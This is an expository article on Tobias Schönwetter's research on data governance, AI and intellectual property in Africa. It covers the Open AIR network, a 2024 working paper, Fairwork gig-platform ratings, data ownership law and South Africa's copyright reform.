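# Tobias Schönwetter on artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa

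## Schönwetter's work and the Open AIR network

Tobias Schönwetter is an intellectual property and technology lawyer at the University of Cape Town. Since the mid-2000s he has written, under the spelling Schonwetter, about copyright and access to knowledge in African countries. He later turned to data and, most recently, to artificial intelligence (AI). This later work deals with who gains from the data that people and firms in Africa produce, whether anyone can own it, and how far states should control it. He did much of this research with colleagues in Open African Innovation Research (Open AIR), a network of scholars in Africa and Canada that he co-leads.

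Data governance means the laws, policies, institutions and practices that determine how people and organisations collect, hold, share and use data. Examples include a privacy statute, a statistics office's habits about what it publishes, and a competition authority's powers over a company that holds far more customer records than its rivals.

Intellectual property is a set of legal rights over creations and inventions. Copyright covers works such as books, music and software, patents cover inventions, and trade secret law protects valuable information that a firm keeps confidential. Each lets the holder prevent certain uses of the protected material or charge for permission. Intellectual property and data governance overlap when a firm claims something like property in a dataset, and when a computer has to copy protected works to analyse them.

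### From copyright to open data

Schönwetter took his first law degree in Hamburg and his master's and doctorate in Cape Town. Both theses were about copyright, according to his University of Cape Town staff profile, *Associate Professor Tobias Schonwetter*. His 2005 master's thesis dealt with "fair use", the principle that people may use a protected work for some purposes without permission, and how digitisation and the internet affected it in South Africa. His 2009 doctoral thesis, *Safeguarding a fair copyright balance*, concerned the balance between those who hold rights in a work and those who need to use it, and its subtitle refers to lessons from "a developing country perspective". His public advocacy focused on education, and in July 2010 the newspaper *Business Day* interviewed him for an article headlined "Outdated copyright law 'blocks access by students'".

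Around the same time he worked on the African Copyright and Access to Knowledge project, for which he wrote the South African country study and the comparative review of findings. He also served as Regional Coordinator for Africa and South African legal lead at Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences that let authors permit reuse of their work in advance. At the consultancy PwC, he was senior manager for technology and innovation law. According to Open AIR's short biography, *Tobias Schonwetter*, he held both the Creative Commons and PwC posts before he joined the network.

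He is now an associate professor in Cape Town's Department of Commercial Law, director of the law faculty's Intellectual Property Unit and founding director of its iNtaka Centre for Law and Technology. In 2019 he joined the Open Science Advisory Board of South Africa's Department of Science and Innovation. Open science means sharing research results and the data behind them for others to use. He also advises government entities in South Africa, according to the University of Ottawa's *Tobias Schonwetter* page. The Intellectual Property Unit has sent the trade department several submissions on the country's long-running copyright reform.

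By 2015 Schönwetter, a copyright lawyer, had extended his work from books to datasets with a study of how Kenya and the City of Cape Town licensed their open data. People need a licence to know what they may lawfully do with a dataset, even when it is already online. The study was part of an international project on open data in developing countries. He later took part in a network on open and collaborative science, and in 2019 he published a chapter with C.H. Powell on the internet and human rights in Africa, alongside work on intellectual property in African trade agreements.

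The balance of topics in Schönwetter's publications matters to anyone who wants to cite him as an authority on data. The University of Cape Town's list of his publications runs to about 2019. Two titles, both from 2015, are about open data. Most of the others are about copyright, access to knowledge and innovation policy, and AI appears in none of the titles.

### Open AIR and the problem of control and access

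In its annual report for 2024–25, Open AIR describes itself as a "network-of-networks" that connects roughly 150 experts. It has researchers in more than 20 African countries. Its six hubs are university units and a national law institute in Cairo, Lagos and Abuja, Nairobi, Cape Town, Johannesburg and Ottawa. Schönwetter represents Cape Town on the steering committee, a group of academics from the hubs that sets research priorities. The network argues for African interests in the forums where states negotiate rules on innovation, though all four of its core funders in 2024–25 were Canadian and the Ottawa hub runs its administration.

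Since it began, the network has focused on how to balance control over knowledge with access to it. Open AIR argues that exclusive rights often reproduce inequality in practice. Its standard example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when control over vaccine technology limited who could make and obtain vaccines. The network still acknowledges the classic assumption behind intellectual property law, that exclusive rights give inventors and investors a reason to spend money on something others could otherwise copy for free, and that the public benefits later. Its researchers look for arrangements in which people share knowledge and still earn a living from it, rather than concluding that exclusive rights should be abolished.

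Much of the early evidence came from case studies. In the chapter *Open Innovation in Africa*, De Beer, Armstrong, Schönwetter and seven co-authors summarise studies of open and collaborative innovation that the network carried out between 2010 and 2014, along with an exercise in imagining possible futures. They observe that systems built on exchanges of knowledge are "often, although not always" more inclusive than exclusive. Schönwetter also co-edited the network's 2014 book on the subject, *Innovation and Intellectual Property: Collaborative Dynamics in Africa*.

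### The scoping study and the project of 2023–26

The network began to treat data as a subject in its own right through a study of regulation. In 2021 and 2022, steering committee members Jeremy de Beer, Caroline Ncube, Chidi Oguamanam, Nagla Rizk and Schönwetter surveyed how rules help or hinder innovation in poorer countries, with funding from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body. Their report, *Regulation for Innovation*, came out in late 2022 and covers health, the digital economy and clean technology. Its broad definition of "regulation" includes national laws on intellectual property, competition, communications, investment and trade, as well as international regimes, informal norms and the rules that industries set for themselves.

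This was a scoping study, meant to identify what deserved research. At least two later working papers draw on it. One is Ncube and de Beer's *Trade Rules as Regulatory Tools for Inclusive Innovation* (2024), which presents their views rather than Schönwetter's. The other is his paper with Rizk on data.

The study also led to a larger project, *Regulation for Innovation Supporting SDGs*, which runs from 2023 to 2026. (The SDGs are the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as poverty, health and climate.) Schönwetter and de Beer direct the project, the Cape Town hub administers it, and IDRC funds it. The network's annual report lists the funding as 1,918,700 Canadian dollars, while IDRC's page, *Regulation for innovation supporting Sustainable Development Goals*, lists 1,984,900 over 39 months.

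Open AIR's *Regulation for Innovation* page lists three areas for the project. In global health, the researchers examine how intellectual property, licensing and competition policy affect access to medicines and vaccines. In digital governance, they study how data regulation and cross-border trade shape who can take part in the digital economy. The third area is low-carbon technology under the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement meant to create a single African market. IDRC names this area as the project's central focus.

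Open AIR holds that overly restrictive intellectual property or data rules can block the sharing of knowledge, and that weak competition policy can entrench dominant global companies. On this view, a poorer country may suffer from too much regulation of one kind and too little of another at the same time, so a general call for "more" or "less" regulation is of little use to it. Schönwetter raises both concerns throughout his writing on data.

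### The 2024 working paper

Schönwetter's main statement on the subject is *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology* (Open AIR Working Paper 29, August 2024), written with Rizk, a professor of economics at The American University in Cairo and founder of its Access to Knowledge for Development Center. The paper is about low- and middle-income countries, a World Bank grouping that includes most African states, and starts with the uses of data for development. Better data on where poor people live and what they need can improve policies against poverty, and well-managed patient records can help predict disease. A table derived from the World Bank matches each of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals to some kind of data. Rizk and Schönwetter add that data and technology can also widen the gaps that development policy is meant to close, and that the outcome depends largely on governance.

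Within governance they put regulation first, a lawyer's and an economist's emphasis, and call it the "crucial engine". Following the OECD, they say that data regulation applies to data from creation to deletion and covers privacy, intellectual property, competition and empowerment.

The method had two parts. Rizk and Schonwetter reviewed academic writing and "gray literature", which here means reports from institutions that work on data governance. They also carried out a mapping exercise, listing the relevant institutions and regulators, the legal instruments already in place, and the gaps. From the two together they selected six sets of challenges:

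- digital divides, meaning unequal access to digital technology and unequal ability to use it and contribute to it, both between countries and within them;
- the data divide and competition in digital markets, where large corporations can buy, gather and analyse data on a scale that small firms cannot match;
- AI, bias and inaccuracy, including the harm that follows when datasets leave out groups such as informal workers, women and migrants;
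- cross-border data flows, and the tension between national rules and a global internet;
- data and platform work, which concerns people who find work through apps and online platforms, and what those platforms do with their data;
- intellectual property, including data ownership.

They say that the list is incomplete and that it largely leaves out taxation and fiscal incentives. They do not report how many sources they read, how they searched for them, or how they decided which challenges to include. The selection therefore rests on the informed judgement of two specialists, and readers cannot check it as they could a systematic review. They also gathered no new data for the paper. The fieldwork in it comes from other projects, chiefly studies of gig platforms in Egypt and South Africa for Fairwork, a research network that scores such platforms on how they treat workers. Rizk's Cairo centre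 did the Egyptian part.

Rizk and Schonwetter conclude that the data divide and competition, platform work, and intellectual property (including data ownership) need "urgent research and engagement". They say all three tend to involve asymmetries that favour market concentration, which widens development gaps. The other three issues on the list are digital divides, AI bias and cross-border data flows.

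That is surprising in a 2024 paper on data and technology. AI bias gets the longest discussion of the six topics, about four pages, and then drops out of the priorities. The stated reason also fits cross-border flows better than the ranking suggests, since Rizk and Schonwetter themselves write that such flows may amplify market concentration by making it easier for global firms to enter new markets. Cross-border trade is also at the centre of the digital strand of their own 2023–26 project. Their wording partly explains this, because they rank topics by the urgency of research and engagement rather than by harm. A topic on which the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union have already produced principles and laws might reasonably wait, but Rizk and Schonwetter do not make that argument.

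The paper also covers AI under intellectual property, where it discusses copyright in computer-generated works, patents for inventions that AI systems devise, and text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of material, which AI developers rely on). So it does treat the part of AI policy closest to Schönwetter's training as urgent.

Much of the main text reports what others have found or recommended. The claim that poorer countries risk becoming mere suppliers of raw data, for instance, comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Rizk and Schönwetter give their own views mostly in the conclusions, with phrases such as "it is our finding" and "we feel". There they also offer five general propositions. Regulation should draw on several disciplines, and national, regional and global rules should work together. Governments should use communities' knowledge when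 they make rules. Regulators should consider when an old legal category still fits and when a new tool is necessary. Collaboration across borders and sectors should be combined with strong national institutions. Few people in the field would dispute any of these, and Rizk and Schönwetter's views are clearer from their choice of three priorities.

### Talks and writing since the working paper

Schönwetter has published little on AI and data governance. His main work on the subject is this co-written paper, which has about sixteen pages of main text. For the period from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Open AIR also credits him with a workshop on AI and health, along with work on other subjects: a study of unfair competition law in the member states of the African Regional Intellectual Property Organisation, a paper with Bram Van Wiele on borrowing in South African music, and opening remarks on one day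 of a copyright conference.

That workshop was a panel at the 2025 AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has a summary of it on its website. According to Heng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Good*, Schönwetter argued that Africa needs to develop its own legal and policy frameworks for AI, because existing governance is limited and fragmented even though the African Union has made AI a strategic priority. He said that intellectual property drives innovation but can also hinder it, and warned that overly restrictive copyright could keep developers from the datasets they need to train AI health systems. He recommended robust protection where necessary, with flexibility through copyright exceptions.

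Another panellist, Komal Kalha of the pharmaceutical industry's international federation, argued that changing intellectual property law would be premature while countries are still working out how present law applies to AI. But delay is itself harmful if present copyright law already keeps African developers from data, and Schönwetter's case for reform needs evidence that the law has this effect. Heng reports no such evidence from the session, though a short summary of a panel would not necessarily include it.

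In 2026 the African Cyber Law Conference and the Mandela Institute at the Wits School of Law in Johannesburg put Schönwetter on the programme of a policy dialogue on South Africa's future AI policy. His session covered what such a policy must do about intellectual property to protect creators, performers and developers. In April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft national AI policy after internal checks confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The programme entry shows that the organisers consider Schönwetter worth consulting on the replacement, but it gives only the session's question, not his answer.

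The network's next large AI project, *Catalysing AI's Potential in Africa through IP Innovation*, runs from 2025 to 2028 with 744,300 Canadian dollars from IDRC. It covers ownership, authorship and the use of data to train AI models. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria leads it, with Teshager Dagne of York University in Toronto as co-lead. Open AIR names five other collaborators, including Ncube, de Beer and Oguamanam, but not Schönwetter. He is an investigator on the network's other new project, a seven-year partnership on intellectual property and climate technology.

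## Who gains from African data

Rizk and Schönwetter base their account of who gains on a sequence that UNCTAD described in 2021. People and firms in poorer countries produce raw data whenever they use a global platform. The platform's owner, usually an American or Chinese company, combines and analyses the data to produce "digital intelligence", such as a demand forecast or a customer profile. The poorer countries then pay for products built on this intelligence. Rizk and Schönwetter add their own judgement that the sequence is a "vicious circle" and "reminiscent of colonial-era inequities".

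### How data and then markets concentrate

Data is expensive to collect but almost free to copy. A company that has mapped a city's traffic for its taxi service can reuse the map for food delivery at little extra cost. Its cost per customer falls as it grows, which is an economy of scale. A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people join it. More drivers on an app mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers and then more drivers. Both effects favour whichever firm grows large first. Cheap copying explains only the economy of scale, although Rizk and Schonwetter trace both effects to it. Network effects depend on the number of users and would exist even if copying were costly.

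Companies with more data then gain an advantage in the market. A local start-up that cannot gather data in bulk has a weaker product and may never enter the market. Rizk and Schönwetter cite the World Bank's warning that data-driven businesses tend to "tip toward concentrated market structures".

Ride-hailing in Cairo can illustrate this, although the working paper does not trace ride-hailing data through these steps. Each time a passenger books a car, the app records the start, destination, route, time and price of the trip. A single record is worth almost nothing, but Uber has many. It has operated in Egypt since 2014 and has reached more than four million customers there, according to J-PAL's *Ride-Hailing Services to Increase Urban Mobility in Egypt*, a summary of a randomised trial. When the Egyptian Competition Authority reviewed Uber's purchase of its rival Careem, it studied data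 on 270 million trips, according to Gulf Business' *Uber’s acquisition of Careem gets Egyptian nod, with conditions*. A company can use that much data to estimate demand by street and hour, then set fares and assign drivers accordingly. Passengers pay for this through the fare and drivers through the company's commission. A new competitor has no trip history, so it sends cars to the wrong places and loses passengers before it has enough data to improve.

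The example only partly fits the theory. A fare also pays for fuel, the car and the driver's time, so it does not show the price of digital intelligence alone. The market also did not stay closed to rivals. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that Uber had long been dominant in Egypt, but that global companies had entered since 2020 and local platforms were also competing. Rivals with enough money may be able to compete without the trip history that a small start-up needs.

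African workers also process some of the data, so describing Africa only as a supplier of "raw data" is incomplete. Fairwork (2025) assessed the AI data company Sama, drawing on research in Kenya and Uganda, and described how data workers clean, label and validate data for machine learning. For these workers, the complaint is about pay. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, cites reports that some of Sama's Kenyan content moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and adds that investigations and court actions have since led to a review.

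### Data lock

Data can also sit unused inside the country that produced it, a problem Rizk calls "data lock". Government data is locked when outsiders cannot access it, or when officials do not update it or disclose how they collected it. Published data can still be locked if people need a licence to reuse it or if computers cannot read its format. Rizk and Schönwetter give the example of health records, which often stay inside national information systems.

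Firms restrict access to their data because a dataset that rivals lack gives them an advantage. Suppose a start-up in Cairo wants to run minibuses where public transport is scarce. It needs to know where people live, where they work and how they travel. The statistics office may have data on homes and workplaces, and a ride-hailing company may have data on travel. If both refuse to share, the start-up must collect all the data itself before it earns anything.

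Egypt's 2018 ride-hailing law requires companies to keep customer data for 180 days and give it to the authorities on request, according to Digital Watch's *Egyptian parliament adopts a new law to regulate ride-sharing services*. The state can therefore obtain the trip records that start-ups would want, but the law doesn't require companies to share them with anyone else.

### People missing from the data

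Opening a dataset does not help people who were never in it. Rizk and Schonwetter describe gaps in data on informal workers, women and migrants, which affect credit ratings and social protection, among other things. In its 2022/23 ratings for Egypt, Fairwork (2023) put the informal sector at 63 percent of the labour force and noted that informal workers do not appear in national statistics.

Averages can hide people even when the statistics include them, a problem Rizk calls "data blur". In Egypt, for example, Fairwork puts unemployment in 2021 at 9.3 percent overall but 24.3 percent among women. A ministry that saw only the overall rate would have little reason to design a programme for women. Rizk and Schönwetter recommend household surveys and other data that researchers gather from the bottom up.

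Even the number of platform workers is uncertain. *Egypt gig economy workers face rough ride*, an AFP report in The Financial Express, put it at 100,000 to 200,000 in Egypt. Fairwork (2023) estimated 135,000 for South Africa by taking a pre-pandemic estimate of about 30,000 and assuming that growth had matched the global trend. A government that wanted to extend social insurance to these workers could not budget for it with much confidence.

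AI systems can make such gaps worse. A lender might train a model on its past borrowers, nearly all of whom had payslips. The model would contain no information about how reliably street vendors repay, and it would score a missing payslip as a risk. The lender would turn the vendors away and never record their repayments, so its next model would have the same gap. Rizk and Schonwetter want regulation to require that specialists and representatives of the people affected take part in building algorithms. That might reveal the problem earlier, but someone would still have to collect the missing data.

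Some people have reasons to stay out of the data. Fairwork observes that many informal workers consider not paying tax an advantage, and the security agencies' access to ride-hailing records shows that the state can use data for more than taxation. Rizk and Schönwetter ask for privacy protection along with better data, but they do not discuss what should happen when a group would rather not be counted.

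### What the platform ratings show

The working paper's most concrete evidence comes from platform work. Fairwork scores each platform out of ten on five principles:

- fair pay, meaning at least the minimum wage after the worker's costs;
- fair conditions, chiefly protection from the risks of the job;
- fair contracts, with terms that workers can find and understand;
- fair management, including a way to appeal decisions and a policy against discrimination;
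- fair representation, meaning that workers can organise and be heard.

Each principle is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only after the first. Researchers study documents, approach managers and interview six to ten workers per platform, a sample that Fairwork does not present as representative. A missing point means the researchers found no proof of compliance, so a company that refuses to cooperate may score lower than its actual practices deserve.

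Rizk and Schönwetter report that home-grown start-ups in Egypt and South Africa did relatively well in Fairwork's ratings, "in sharp contrast" to large multinationals. They rely on the 2021 ratings, although newer ones for both countries had come out before August 2024. In Egypt, Fairwork rated seven platforms in 2021 and ten in 2022/23.

| Platform in Egypt | Origin | 2021 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
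| Orcas | Egypt | 4 | 6 |
| Breadfast | Egypt | not rated | 6 |
| Mrsool | Gulf | 4 | 6 |
| FilKhedma | Egypt | 5 | 5 |
| Talabat | Gulf | 1 | 4 |
| Uber | United States | 1 | 3 |
| Swvl | Egypt, now regional | 3 | 1 |
| Elmenus | Egypt | not rated | 1 |
| Taskty | Egypt | not rated | 1 |
| inDrive | global | not rated | 0 |

The newer scores weaken the claim for Egypt. The five start-ups that Fairwork calls home-grown average 3.8, compared with 1.5 for the two global companies and 5 for the two from the Gulf. Two of the five scored only one point. The type of work may also explain part of the difference between the home-grown and global companies, because both global companies are ride-hailing firms, whereas Orcas sells tutoring and FilKhedma sells home services.

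The contrast held in South Africa, where the local platform getTOD led Fairwork's 2021 ratings with nine points. Uber and Uber Eats fell from four points that year to two in 2022 and none in 2023, according to Hypertext's *Gig worker safety and discrimination cited in latest Fairwork SA report* (2024). In 2023 Fairwork gave six points each to SweepSouth and Mr D Food and four to Home+. As of August 2026 Fairwork listed no later ratings for either country.

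In Fairwork's 2022 ratings for Kenya, the Spanish delivery company Glovo and the Kenyan platform Little each scored four points, while SweepSouth and Uber each scored two. SweepSouth scored seven that year in South Africa, its home country, according to UCT News' *New ratings of service apps' labour practices aim to inform consumer choices*. The difference between SweepSouth's two scores suggests that local law and management matter as well as ownership.

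Workers describe worse conditions at the local firms than the scores suggest. More than a dozen cleaners, former employees and customers described low pay, penalties for sick days and poor safety on apps such as SweepSouth, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Gig workers across Africa face abuse & exploitation*, which lists FilKhedma among the largest such platforms. Olage (2026) reports in *Gig Workers in Kenya Struggle With Unsafe Conditions and Falling Earnings* that Human Rights Watch more recently found low pay, unsafe conditions and limited legal protection in Kenya's gig economy.

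FilKhedma is also the working paper's success story. Fairwork's *Egypt* reports that, after talks with the Egyptian Fairwork team, to which Rizk belongs, the company agreed to adopt a data management policy that follows the European Union's data protection regulation. Breadfast later added a data protection policy, and Orcas reworded a statement on personal data. These changes are real, but they require little of the companies and do not affect the use of data to allocate jobs and pay. In South Africa in 2023, Fairwork found no platform that could show that the values behind its algorithms were transparent. Rizk and Schönwetter recognise this larger problem. They argue that control over workers' data makes insecure work more insecure, and they want workers to have data rights alongside rights to benefits, safety and organisation.

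Their example of bad regulation is Egypt's Resolution 2180 of 2019. Small local firms saw it as tailored to the large ride-hailing companies because it required payments that the small firms and their drivers could not afford. The resolution appears to implement the 2018 ride-hailing law. A company must pay 30 million Egyptian pounds for a five-year licence, according to Enterprise's *Uber applies for license under ride-hailing legislation* (2020), though Enterprise had earlier described that sum as the maximum. That is about 333 pounds for each of the 90,000 drivers Uber had in 2019, while a start-up with 500 drivers that paid the full sum would owe 60,000 pounds per driver. Uber and Careem welcomed the law when parliament passed it, according to The National's *Careem, Uber hail Egypt law regulating ride-sharing services*.

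The small firms' complaint is plausible, but the law also helps drivers by obliging companies to register them for social insurance, a protection that Fairwork says most other platform workers lack. A fee that rose with the number of drivers could have kept this benefit without shutting out small companies.

### The proposed remedies

Most of the remedies in the working paper come from the World Bank, UNCTAD and other institutions. Competition law would let an authority punish a dominant firm for abusing its position, or stop a merger that would combine two rivals' data. Rizk and Schönwetter cite a law firm's survey that found 19 African countries strengthening their competition rules. They also quote UNCTAD's warning that no country's authority can deal with the largest digital companies alone.

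They cite the World Bank's proposal that potential rivals should have access to "essential sources of market data". Egypt has tried something similar, in a case they do not discuss. When Uber bought Careem, Egypt's competition authority required the companies to give new competitors access to Uber's mapping and trip data, and to let users who consented take their data elsewhere, according to Egypt Independent. It also capped fare increases and froze the commission rate. Data is easy to copy, which helps large firms grow but also makes this remedy practical, because Uber can share a dataset without losing it.

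The remedy could fail in several ways. Old trips lose their value as a city changes, and a trip record can reveal where someone lives even without a name attached. The commitments were limited to five years from the closing of the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Egypt okays Uber acquisition of Careem*. A start-up that obtained the data would still need the licence. Platforms can also get around price controls by raising other charges, as Fairwork found some did after Kenya capped commissions at 18 percent.

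Rizk and Schönwetter's "priority list" includes freedom of information, open data and open government, which concern data that governments hold. A freedom of information law gives people a legal right to ask for records. Rizk and Schönwetter count three of 22 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with such a law, though they also describe Morocco's 2018 law, which would make four. Egypt has none. Where a law exists, weak enforcement can make it ineffective, and people still cannot obtain data that the state never collected.

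If governments opened their data, start-ups would not have to request it, because officials would publish datasets in usable form from the outset. Egypt already has a national portal but still has data lock. Rizk and Schönwetter point to indexes that rank governments on openness, which give campaigners some leverage. They do not address the objection that Uber can use open data too, and that the firms with the most analysts may gain the most from it. Publication helps small companies most when a lack of data, rather than of money or staff, holds them back.

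Tax breaks and other incentives would address the shortage of money. Rizk and Schönwetter argue for supporting local start-ups partly so that they can become models of fair work. Judging by the Egyptian scores, this support should probably be tied to pay and safety so that it goes to firms that treat workers better. Supporting every home-grown platform would have rewarded Elmenus and Taskty as well as Orcas.

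For AI systems, they report a proposal from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, for algorithmic impact assessments. An agency would examine whom a system might harm before deciding whether to use it. This could stop a biased credit or welfare system before it did damage, but only if the assessors had the power to reject it. They would also need information about the people missing from the training data, or the assessment would overlook the same people as the system.

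### Testing the extraction argument

Rizk and Schonwetter cite UNCTAD for the claim that some global companies keep most of the value created from poorer countries' data, but they do not measure the loss themselves. *Digital Sovereignty or Data Colony*, a more recent policy brief by Genesis Analytics for a research programme that IDRC supports, repeats the argument. It puts AI's contribution to the world economy at up to $15.7 trillion by 2030 and forecasts that 85 percent of the gains will go to North America, China and Europe. These figures estimate where AI will raise output, but they do not show how much of the gain would come from African data or what Africans would otherwise have earned from the same data.

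In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) list "data-colonial dependency" among the continent's risks and compare the strategies of American and Chinese companies to a "digital land grab". Their examples include Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, though a defender of foreign platforms could cite the same investment as a benefit.

The benefits to users can be large. In a Cairo trial summarised by J-PAL, researchers working with Uber gave randomly chosen passengers discounts between July and December 2019. Those who paid half price travelled about 61 kilometres more by Uber each week than the comparison group, which averaged under 14 kilometres, and their total travel rose by nearly 49 percent. Women with the half-price fares reported feeling safer. But the participants were already Uber customers and were richer and better educated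 than most people in Cairo. Distance travelled in private vehicles also rose by 74 percent, which probably increased pollution. The trial measured the effect of cheaper rides, which a local company could in principle also offer.

Critics of the platforms concede part of this case. Salami grants that large technology companies have improved internet access in underserved areas. Rizk and Schönwetter note that global platforms host small businesses in poorer countries and that online work is promising for skilled people there. These benefits do not refute the extraction argument, because a passenger in Cairo can be better off with Uber while most of the profit and expertise builds up elsewhere. They do mean the argument is stronger as a claim that gains are shared unequally than as a claim that African countries lose outright. To show a loss, researchers would have to estimate what companies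 earn from African users' data, subtract the value of the services, wages, investment and taxes that stay in the country, and compare the result with what local firms could have achieved.

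## Who owns data and who may use it to build AI

Saying that foreign companies extract African data implies that somebody in Africa had a claim to it first. Privacy law supplies only part of such a claim. It gives people some control over information that identifies them, such as a name linked to a clinic visit, but it doesn't cover bus arrival times or settle who may sell or withhold a dataset. Rizk and Schönwetter argue that debates about data regulation concentrate on privacy and security, and that a complete framework must also deal with property, including property in data that identifies nobody.

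They quote Francis Gurry, then head of WIPO, who asked in 2020 whether the incentives should lie with the origin of the data, the person it describes or whoever collects it. Gurry left the question for the future, and they don't name an owner either. For the existing law, they draw on *Ownership of Open Data* (2016), their Open AIR colleague de Beer's analysis for the agriculture and nutrition sector.

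### What existing law protects

Copyright doesn't cover facts, so anyone may repeat a rainfall figure or a crop price. It can cover the way someone has selected and arranged facts. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect compilations that count as "intellectual creations", but countries apply different standards. The United States requires minimal creativity, Canada requires skill and judgment, and Kenya requires only "sufficient effort". A plain alphabetical list of seed dealers might therefore be protected in Kenya but not in the United States.

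The European Union adds a separate right for databases that took substantial investment but little creativity. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing substantial parts. The EU created this right in 1996 to attract investment in databases, but its own evaluation about ten years later found "no proven impact" on their production. De Beer names Mexico as the other notable place with such a right.

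Trade secret protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, valuable and safeguarded. It probably suits Uber's trip records better than copyright does, because the records are facts that outsiders cannot see. Rizk and Schonwetter warn that overzealous trade secret protection can also hide how an algorithm works.

All three rights favour the collector. De Beer concludes that most ownership rights go to the intermediaries that invest in databases, and few to the people who provide the data. A farmer whose tractor sends readings to its manufacturer almost certainly has no property claim to them, and typically agreed to the collection as a condition of sale. Privacy law helps only if the readings identify a person. Communities are in a somewhat better position when data records their traditional knowledge. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, requires its members to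 provide for prior consent and a share of the benefits, though many countries have not joined it.

De Beer proposes four alternatives to simply giving farmers and communities new property rights, because these could cause serious complications for organisations that publish open data. The alternatives are a shared charter among organisations, model laws, a certification scheme that consumers could recognise, and an international treaty. He also points out that a licence passes on only existing rights in data and binds only the parties to it.

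### The Kenyan and Cape Town portals

A year earlier, Willmers, van Schalkwyk and Schonwetter (2015) asked how two African open data initiatives licensed their data, and whether licensing is a good measure of openness. They chose Kenya's national portal and the City of Cape Town's because these were among the most prolific on the continent, so less active governments may well have had worse problems. They read each initiative's policies and terms of use, then interviewed people inside it to fill gaps in the documents.

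The study distinguishes data that people can download for free from data that they may also lawfully adapt and republish. Kenya's government data portal, which opened in 2011, aimed to offer the second kind. By June 2015 it held more than 500 datasets, and its terms did not restrict commercial or other reuse. The labels on individual datasets were inconsistent. Some carried a Creative Commons waiver of all rights, others the words "Public Domain", and some had no label. Staff had chosen "Public Domain" partly because it was easier to understand and appeared near the top of a drop-down menu. The national statistics bureau reserved all rights on its own website and allowed only personal, non-commercial use, even though the portal offered some of the bureau's data without restriction.

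Cape Town's portal was five months old and held 33 datasets. The city had consulted Creative Commons South Africa, found the standard Creative Commons licences too generic about misuse, and written its own terms. These let people use the data free of charge but forbade them to alter any content, or to copy the city's intellectual property without written consent. City staff still maintained that the data was available for any kind of use. Willmers and colleagues judged that the terms protected the city well but would send users back to ask permission, which open licences are meant to avoid. The wording of the terms supports this criticism, although Schönwetter was not a detached judge of the city's decision. The article discloses that he had taken part in the consultation as legal lead for Creative Commons.

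Nine years later, Rizk and Schonwetter called for rules that give "adequate protection for those involved in data collection and data creation" and also make data easier to share and reuse. Cape Town had wanted both protection and easier reuse. Officials worried about liability, and some feared that departments would lose income from data they sold. The terms that reassured them made the data harder to use. Part of this conflict was avoidable, because Creative Commons licences already limit the licensor's liability. Lost income is harder to fix by rewriting the terms, because the money would have to be replaced.

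### Three questions about AI

The working paper's three AI issues come from the United Kingdom's Intellectual Property Office, which identified them from 92 responses to a call for views. This is an odd starting point for a paper that calls for rules developed for poorer countries and with strong input from them, although all three issues do arise in South Africa.

South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 already protects works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author, so the copyright belongs to a person or company. Rizk and Schönwetter mention doubts about whether an AI system can be "original" and a fear that such protection devalues human creativity, but they don't say whether South Africa should keep the rule. Most countries have refused to recognise AI as an author, according to CIPIT's *Rethinking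 Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy* (2026), a brief from Strathmore University's intellectual property centre in Nairobi. South African law is consistent with that refusal, but it can protect output that would have no copyright elsewhere.

Text and data mining matters more to people who build AI. A developer copies a large body of text, sound or images, converts it into a form that a computer can process, and then runs software that finds patterns in it. Copyright restricts the copying. Without a suitable exception, the developer needs permission from every rights holder, and the rights holders of old newspapers or recordings may be unknown. Rizk and Schönwetter say that copyright may hamper AI development where exceptions are missing or too narrow. CIPIT says more firmly that developers fall back on open sources that are limited or biased, but neither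 source measures how often this happens.

The remaining issue is patents on inventions that AI devises. In 2021 South Africa granted a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected an application that named the same system. South Africa's patent office did not examine the substance of applications at the time, so the grant is weak evidence that South African law accepts machines as inventors. Rizk and Schönwetter treat the grant as a sign that research is urgent. They report a concern that AI could produce so many patents that they form "thickets", in which a small firm needs permission from many patent holders to sell a single product.

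### The Copyright Amendment Bill

The Copyright Amendment Bill, which Parliament first passed in 2019 but is still not law, might give South African developers a broader right to copy. The current Act permits "fair dealing" for a closed list of purposes. The bill would replace this with "fair use", which permits copying for an open-ended list of purposes, including research, if the use passes a test of fairness, according to *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026).

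President Cyril Ramaphosa sent the bill back to Parliament in 2020, received a revised version in February 2024, and referred it to the Constitutional Court that October. On 26 June 2026, the court upheld fair use and the exceptions for temporary copies and for libraries and archives, according to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). It struck down five subsections on educational copying, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that these subsections went further than the right to education required, displaced the state's duty to pay for textbooks, and could substantially affect the publishers' market.

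The ruling did not change the law that developers work under. SAMRO (2026), the music rights organisation, stressed that Parliament must deal with the unconstitutional provisions before the bill can proceed. Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that in October 2026 Blind SA, which was suing the trade minister over a related treaty, still believed the minister had to take the next step. Blind SA wants the minister to reintroduce the bill without the five subsections. Even then, anyone harmed by fair use in practice could bring a new challenge.

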